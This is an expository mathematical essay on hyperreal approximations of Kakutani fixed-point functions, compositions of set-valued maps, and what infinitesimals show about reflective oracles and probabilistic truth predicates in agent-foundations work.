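The standard part f of a hyper-continuous function ∗f always has a closed graph, although Garrabrant lists this as a condition in his claim. Suppose points on the graph of f converge to a point p. Then for every positive integer k, the graph of ∗f has points within 1/k of p. As Fletcher and colleagues explain, hyperreal numbers built from sequences are countably saturated, which means that any nested sequence of nonempty internal sets has a common element. So some point on the graph of ∗f is within 1/k of p for every k. Its standard part is p, so p is on the graph of f.

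### The steep ramp at infinitesimal scale

Since ε has terms 1/n, the hyperreal version of the running example has a ramp between −ε and ε, where it follows the line −x/ε. It sends ε/2 to −1/2 and ε² to −ε. The infinitesimal 2ε lies outside the ramp, so the function sends it to −1, just as it does 0.001. On the ramp, the function takes each value y between −1 and 1 exactly once, at −yε. All these inputs have standard part 0, so taking standard parts collapses the ramp into the vertical segment.

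A function is S-continuous if it sends infinitely close inputs to infinitely close outputs. According to *Nonstandard analysis of the behavior of ergodic means of dynamical systems* (2012), the standard part of an internal function with this property is an ordinary continuous function. The ramp is not S-continuous at 0, because 0 and ε are infinitely close but their outputs are 0 and −1. A point has a set of several outputs exactly when S-continuity fails there.

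The hyperreal function has the advantage that every input has a single output and the fixed point is exact. If the jump is at 1/2, the nth function has the fixed point n/(2n + 2), so the hyperreal function has the fixed point 1/(2 + 2ε), which is infinitesimally less than 1/2. The ramp's height there exactly equals the input. With the set-valued function, we know only that 1/2 belongs to [−1,1].

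The standard parts of hyper-continuous functions are the continuous graph limits that Theorem 1 already covers, so the method does not establish a fixed point for any new functions. The fixed point that the hyperreal argument produces still depends on the approximating functions, and sometimes on the ultrafilter, so the method does not make fixed points unique either.

The infinitesimal part of a fixed point also depends on the choice of approximation. For any a between −1 and 1, the ramps a − nx, cut off at heights 1 and −1, converge to the same set-valued function as the original ramps. The corresponding hyperreal function has the fixed point aε/(1 + ε). Its standard part is always 0, but its infinitesimal part changes with a. Ramps of slope −n² also have the same limit, but their hyperreal version falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2ε² instead of 2ε, so a Kakutani function does not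 determine a unique infinitesimal structure.

There is also no general algorithm for locating a fixed point. *Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics* (2016) proves that Kakutani's theorem is equivalent to a non-constructive principle called LLPO. In one form, LLPO states that every real number is either at least 0 or at most 0. This is obvious in ordinary mathematics, but there is no general method for determining which alternative holds from approximations to the number. The fixed point of f_t jumps from 0 to 1 as t passes 1/2, so a method that located a fixed point of f_t to within 1/4 would also establish either that t is at most 1/2 or that t is at least 1/2. Any such method must stop after finitely many approximations to t. If t is exactly 1/2, some numbers on either side of 1/2 fit the same approximations, and the method's answer would be wrong for some of them.

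### Compositions of Kakutani functions

A commenter on the post asked whether Garrabrant's theorem also yields Lassonde's theorem about compositions of Kakutani functions, in which each function takes the previous one's outputs as its inputs. Such a composition need not be a Kakutani function. For example, one function can send every point of a disc to the whole interval [0,1], and a second can wrap the interval once around the rim of the disc. Both are Kakutani functions, but their composition sends every point to the whole rim, which is not convex.

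Lassonde (1989), in *Réduction du cas multivoque au cas univoque dans les problèmes de coïncidence*, nevertheless proves that such compositions have fixed points. He starts with compositions from a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in another dimension) to itself and argues by induction on the number of functions. He shows that it is enough to consider the case in which the first function is continuous. A continuous function followed by a Kakutani function is a Kakutani function, so the first two functions can be combined into one, which shortens the composition. He then extends the theorem to compact functions on convex sets in a large class of infinite-dimensional spaces.

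The commenter expected the hyperreal approach to work because a composition of hyper-continuous functions is hyper-continuous, but saw a difficulty. Suppose ∗f sends x to y, and ∗g sends y′ to z, where y and y′ have the same standard part. The composition of the standard parts then sends the standard part of x to the standard part of z, but the hyperreal composition may not send x to z, because y and y′ can differ by an infinitesimal.

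Taking standard parts after composing can lose most of the values. For example, let ∗f be the constant 0 and let ∗g be the steep ramp. The standard part of ∗g sends 0 to all of [−1,1], so the composition of the standard parts sends every point to the whole interval. But ∗g sends 0 to 0, so the hyperreal composition is the constant 0, and so is its standard part.

But it never adds any, and that is enough for a fixed point. Let f_1, …, f_m be Kakutani functions that lead from a nonempty compact convex set K through other compact convex sets and back to K, all in finite-dimensional spaces. By Theorem 2, each f_i is the standard part of a hyper-continuous function ∗f_i. (If f_i starts from a single point, Theorem 2 may fail, but one can let ∗f_i be constant at any one of the outputs.) The composition of the ∗f_i is hyper-continuous, so it has an exact fixed point x_0. Let x_1 = ∗f_1(x_0), x_2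 = ∗f_2(x_1), and so on up to x_m = x_0. For each i, the standard part of x_i is one of the values of f_i at the standard part of x_(i−1). Since x_m = x_0, the standard part of x_0 is a fixed point of the composition of the f_i.

A better choice of approximating functions can also recover the lost values. In the example, the constant 0 can be replaced by the functions sin(nx)/n, which converge to it. Applying the nth ramp to sin(nx)/n gives −sin(nx), and the graphs of these functions fill the whole square as n grows. The same idea works for any Kakutani function f followed by a continuous graph limit g, if f starts from a set with more than one point. We first approximate g by a continuous function. We then widen the values of f slightly and approximate the widened function closely enough that the outputs of this second approximation pass near every input at which the approximation of g must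 be evaluated. Repeating this argument backwards from the last function shows that every composition of Kakutani functions between finite-dimensional compact convex sets is a continuous graph limit, again if the first set has more than one point. So Theorem 1 does imply the finite-dimensional case of Lassonde's theorem.

A shorter proof uses only Kakutani's theorem. Ben-El-Mechaiekh (1990), in *The Coincidence Problem for Compositions of Set-Valued Maps*, points out that fixed points of compositions follow almost immediately from products when all the spaces are well behaved, as finite-dimensional ones are. Let f be a Kakutani function from X to Y and g one from Y to X. Let h send each pair (x, y) to the set of all pairs whose first member is in g(y) and whose second is in f(x). Then h is a Kakutani function on the set of pairs, so it has a fixed point (x, y). This means that y is in f(x)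 and x is in g(y), so x is a fixed point of the composition. For a longer chain of functions, the same argument uses lists with one point from each set.

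## What the infinitesimals say about reflective oracles and truth predicates

Garrabrant ends the post with a paragraph on agent foundations that he calls "even more vague" than what precedes it. He suggests that a reflective oracle or a probabilistic truth predicate is in effect "zooming in" on the area around a specific probability, and that nesting calls to it zooms in further. He gives no calculation to support this, but one can supply one for oracles by replacing the jump in the oracle's definition with a ramp.

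### Reflective oracles built from ramps

A query to an oracle O consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The program may flip coins and may consult O itself, but it must halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, then O(M, p) = 0.

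If the probability is exactly p, O may answer 1 with any probability. O's answers to separate calls are independent. When players in a game use such queries to choose between two actions, O is reflective on those queries if and only if the players' mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues consider lists that give each query a probability that the oracle O answers 1, and each program a value representing its probability of returning 1. They count a program partway through its run as a program too, so each value follows from the values one step later. For example, if program M's next step is a query that O answers 1 with probability q, then M's value is q times its value after the answer 1, plus (1 − q) times its value after the answer 0. A set-valued function maps each list to the set of all lists that update the values by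 one step and answer every query correctly according to the old values. A list that belongs to its own image describes a reflective oracle.

There are infinitely many programs, so these lists form an infinite-dimensional space. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore use Ky Fan's 1952 generalisation of Kakutani's theorem, which Garrabrant's finite-dimensional theorems do not cover. A finite-dimensional space is enough for a finite set of queries if their programs consult the oracle only about each other and make a limited number of calls. In that case, Fallenstein and colleagues obtain the oracle from a Nash equilibrium of a finite game.

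The ramps carry over to the infinite case. If we give programs with invalid outputs the value 0, the only set-valued part of the construction is the answer at equality. Let v be M's current value, and replace the jump at p with the ramp

1/2 + n(v − p), cut off at 0 and 1.

The update is now continuous, so it has a fixed point by Tychonoff's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to spaces of this kind. The space is also metrizable (a distance function describes convergence in it) because there are only countably many queries and programs, as Cole Wyeth noted in a comment on Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015). The fixed points for n = 1, 2, 3, … therefore have a convergent subsequence.

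The limit is a reflective oracle. The one-step rules are equations between continuous expressions, so they still hold in the limit. Suppose M's value in the limit is above p by d. For large n in the subsequence, its value is above p by at least d/2, and the ramp gives exactly 1 once n is also at least 1/d. So the limiting oracle answers 1, as required. The case below p is symmetrical. One can also treat the whole sequence of fixed points as a single oracle with hyperreal probabilities, whose standard part is reflective.

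### What nested calls can resolve

This example is not from the post. Suppose a program M returns the opposite of O(M, 0.7). If O answers 1 with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. Any definite answer from O would be wrong, because M does the opposite, so a reflective oracle must randomise. It can do so only if M returns 1 with probability exactly 0.7, so q must be 0.3.

With the ramp, q has to satisfy

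q = 1/2 + n((1 − q) − 0.7),

so q = 0.3 + 0.2/(n + 1). This is 0.32 for n = 9 and 0.302 for n = 99. M's probability of returning 1 is therefore slightly below 0.7, by 0.2/(n + 1). The difference disappears in the limit, but a nested query can still detect it.

Let M′ be a program that returns O(M, 0.7), so that it returns 1 with probability q. The ramp answers 1 to the query O(M′, 0.3) with probability

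1/2 + n(q − 0.3) = 1/2 + 0.2n/(n + 1),

which is 0.68 for n = 9, 0.698 for n = 99, and tends to 0.7.

We can replace M with any program that returns 1 with probability r. As r increases, the answer to the plain query at 0.7 rises from 0 to 1 over a window of width 1/n. The nested query multiplies differences by n a second time, so its answer rises from 0 to 1 over a window of width 1/n². For n = 99, the two windows are about 0.01 and 0.0001 wide. In hyperreal terms, the plain query resolves differences of order ε and the nested query those of order ε². Each further level adds another power of ε, which gives a precise version of Garrabrant's "zooming in".

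However, the result depends on the choice of ramp. If the ramp has height c at the threshold instead of 1/2, then q = 0.3 + (c − 0.3)/(n + 1), and the answer to the nested query tends to 2c − 0.3, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With c = 0.4, the limit is 0.5 instead of 0.7.

Reflectivity alone does not determine the nested answer, because M′ returns 1 with probability exactly 0.3 in the limit. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and still choose the rest so that the oracle is reflective on the remaining queries. So for every number between 0 and 1, some reflective oracle answers 1 to O(M′, 0.3) with that probability. The finer scales are features of the approximation, and a reflective oracle need not preserve them.

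Ramps also do not account for all of a reflective oracle's freedom. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to programs that may run forever. The one-step rule requires a program in an endless loop to have the same value at every step, but allows any value. The same is true in every ramp approximation, so this freedom does not come from infinitesimals.

*Logical Induction* requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, and never takes the limit in which they would jump. A trader that wants to buy below 0.3 and sell above it must reduce its orders gradually to zero as the price approaches 0.3 from either side, so Brouwer's theorem is enough.

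### Infinitesimals inside the truth predicate

In 1936, Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, because it could then express a liar sentence. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses, defining the truth of each language in a richer metalanguage and accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. The draft, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, replaces truth with probability.

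Their P is coherent, which means that it comes from a probability distribution over models. A model makes every sentence of the language either true or false and makes all the axioms true. P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. The language also contains a symbol for P, and P('φ') is the language's own term for the probability of φ. The outer reflection principle connects the two. For all sentences φ and rational numbers a and b,

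if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The existence proof again uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. A set-valued function sends P to all coherent distributions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b about P. Such a distribution must assign probability 1 to the sentence "P('φ') < p" if P(φ) is below p, and probability 0 if P(φ) is above p. If P(φ) equals p, this requirement does not determine that probability, so the function has the same jump as the oracle.

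*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The sentence's probability must be exactly 0.3. In models with a total weight of 0.3, that probability is interpreted as a number infinitesimally below 0.3, which makes the sentence true. In the remaining models, it is interpreted as 0.3 or a number infinitesimally above it. This is possible because the models' number systems may contain infinitesimals, even though every P(φ) is an ordinary real number.

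The sentence G, defined by G ⇔ P('G') < 1, shows that infinitesimals are sometimes unavoidable. If P(G) were below 1, then by outer reflection P would assign probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(G) = 1. Outer reflection then implies that, for every positive integer k, P('G') is above 1 − 1/k in almost every model, meaning all models except a set of total weight 0. But G is also true in almost every model, so P('G') is below 1 there. Therefore, in almost every model, P('G') is less than 1 by an infinitesimal.

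This supports Garrabrant's picture more strongly than the oracles do, because the infinitesimal arises without anyone choosing a ramp. It also has the odd consequence that P assigns probability 1 to G, which is false of P itself because G states that its own probability is below 1. If outer reflection used ≤ instead of <, P(G) = 1 would imply P(P('G') = 1) = 1 and hence P(G) = 0, so no such P could exist.

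### Why P cannot endorse its own reflection principle

Outer reflection is a fact about P, stated from outside the language. The corresponding statement inside the language is the inner reflection principle: for all φ, a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1. Even a small positive probability for this principle would be useful, because conditioning on it would then give a system that trusts its own probabilities.

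Outer reflection rules this out. Let R be the sentence "P is coherent and satisfies inner reflection". In any model where G is true, P('G') < 1.

1. If R were true in the model, inner reflection would give P('P('G') < 1') = 1.
2. Since G is provably equivalent to "P('G') < 1", coherence would give P('G') = 1.
3. This contradicts P('G') < 1, so R is false in the model.

Since G is true in almost every model, R is false in almost every model, and P(R) = 0.

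Inner reflection causes this, because P can satisfy outer reflection while assigning probability 1 to its own coherence, at least if the base theory is true of the ordinary numbers. The existence proof still works if we add "P is coherent" to the axioms, because interpreting the symbol as a given coherent P makes the new axiom true, so the sets in the proof are still nonempty.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses the same kind of liar sentence to show that adding a related principle to a minimal set of axioms for self-referential probability produces a contradiction. The principle states that whatever has probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1. The derivation uses a rule that assigns probability 1 to everything the system proves, including consequences of the new principle, so the principle may still hold in some models of the original axioms.

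Garrabrant attributes the failure of inner reflection to limited resolution. He compares it to P not believing a sentence like "if I assign probability less than ε to φ, I also assign it probability less than ε²". Doubting this sentence is reasonable, since a probability of ε/2 is less than ε but much more than ε². The ramps suggest how the comparison works. Suppose P('φ') is b − ε², and a ramp of slope 1/ε determines the probability of the sentence "P('φ') < b". The sentence is true, so inner reflection requires probability 1, but the ramp gives only 1/2 + ε because its width of ε is too large to resolve a difference of ε².

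A weaker form of inner reflection, with an ordinary positive margin, supports this reading. Fix a sentence φ, rational numbers a < b, and a positive rational margin m. P assigns probability 1 to the following statement: if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − m < P('φ') < b + m') > 1 − m. There are two cases:

- **P(φ) is between a and b, inclusive.** Outer reflection gives probability 1 to "a − m < P('φ') < b + m". Applying outer reflection to this sentence in turn gives probability 1 to the conclusion.
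- **P(φ) is below a or above b.** Outer reflection gives probability 0 to the condition "a < P('φ') < b", so the implication has probability 1.

So for each sentence, P assigns probability 1 to its own accuracy within any ordinary margin. Because the argument treats one sentence at a time, it does not show that P assigns probability 1 to a single statement about all sentences. Garrabrant's ε and ε² explain the missing precision, but the impossibility proof does not need them.

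### The comparison with hierarchies

Garrabrant also suggests that infinitesimals make reflective oracles and probabilistic truth predicates look more like hierarchical solutions, such as ordinary halting oracles. Predicting programs that consult a halting oracle takes a stronger oracle, which in turn can't predict programs that consult it, and so on. In Garrabrant's version, the levels are the successively finer scales inside the infinitesimal part of a Kakutani function.

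Prediction is one example of how the two approaches differ. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) considers predictors that average over a class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A machine with an ordinary oracle A cannot compute an optimal predictor for the hypotheses that A makes available. A machine with the next oracle up can, but that oracle also makes more hypotheses available, and the machine cannot compute an optimal predictor for the larger class. With a reflective oracle, the class contains an optimal predictor for itself, so no other oracle is needed.

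Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities, though we may never know how close the current guess is. The original existence proof had left open how powerful a reflective oracle would have to be. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues remark in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the proof implicitly invoked "a continuous 'hierarchy' of oracles", and it had seemed possible that the resulting probabilities would lie beyond every level of the usual hierarchy of halting oracles.

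*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves this by searching through partial oracles. At stage k, a partial oracle assigns a multiple of 2^−k to each of the first k queries. A program can check it in finite time by running the machines in those queries for k steps and looking for violations of reflectivity. Each stage has finitely many candidates, and the search produces a sequence of them that converges to a reflective oracle.

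An ordinary halting oracle can compute anything that is limit-computable. So if a program uses a limit-computable reflective oracle, a single halting oracle can compute the program's output probabilities to any precision, no matter how deeply the program nests its calls or how the reflective oracle fills in any probability lost to non-halting. Nesting calls to a ramp oracle refines the resolution from ε to ε², ε³ and beyond, but it doesn't increase computing power the way moving up a hierarchy of halting oracles does.

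Leike and colleagues also prove that no single program can use every reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. If one could, it would work with a limit-computable reflective oracle. Another program could then use the halting solution to calculate the oracle's answer about the program itself and return the opposite. This program would use no randomness, so the oracle's answer about it would have to be correct, which is a contradiction.

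Particular reflective oracles can still be very powerful. Take an infinite list of different programs T_1, T_2, …, where T_k returns O(T_k, 1/2). If the oracle always answers 1 to this query, T_k always returns 1, so the answer is correct. The same holds for 0. We can therefore make the kth answer 1 if the kth ordinary program halts and 0 if it doesn't, then choose the remaining answers to make the whole oracle reflective. Choosing among fixed points in this way gives an oracle that solves the halting problem with a single call, without nesting.

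Limit-computable probabilistic truth predicates also exist, and their construction uses a standard part. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which reports joint work with Sam Eisenstat, starts from a theory stating that P is coherent and reflective, and uses a halting oracle to extend it to a complete theory. The completed theory may contain 0 < P('φ') < 1/k for every positive integer k. No real number satisfies all of these, so the construction takes the standard part, which is 0. Outer reflection still holds after this step because its inequalities are strict. If the standard part lies strictly between a and b, so does the original value.

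For this to work, the base theory must be unable to rule out any finite pattern of behaviour for the distribution. The definition therefore includes a search for a proof that the distribution does not behave in some particular way, and if the search finds one, the distribution behaves that way. As a result, a consistent base theory can prove very little about the distribution. This makes the distribution less useful for its main potential purpose, letting an agent reason in detail about its own probabilities.
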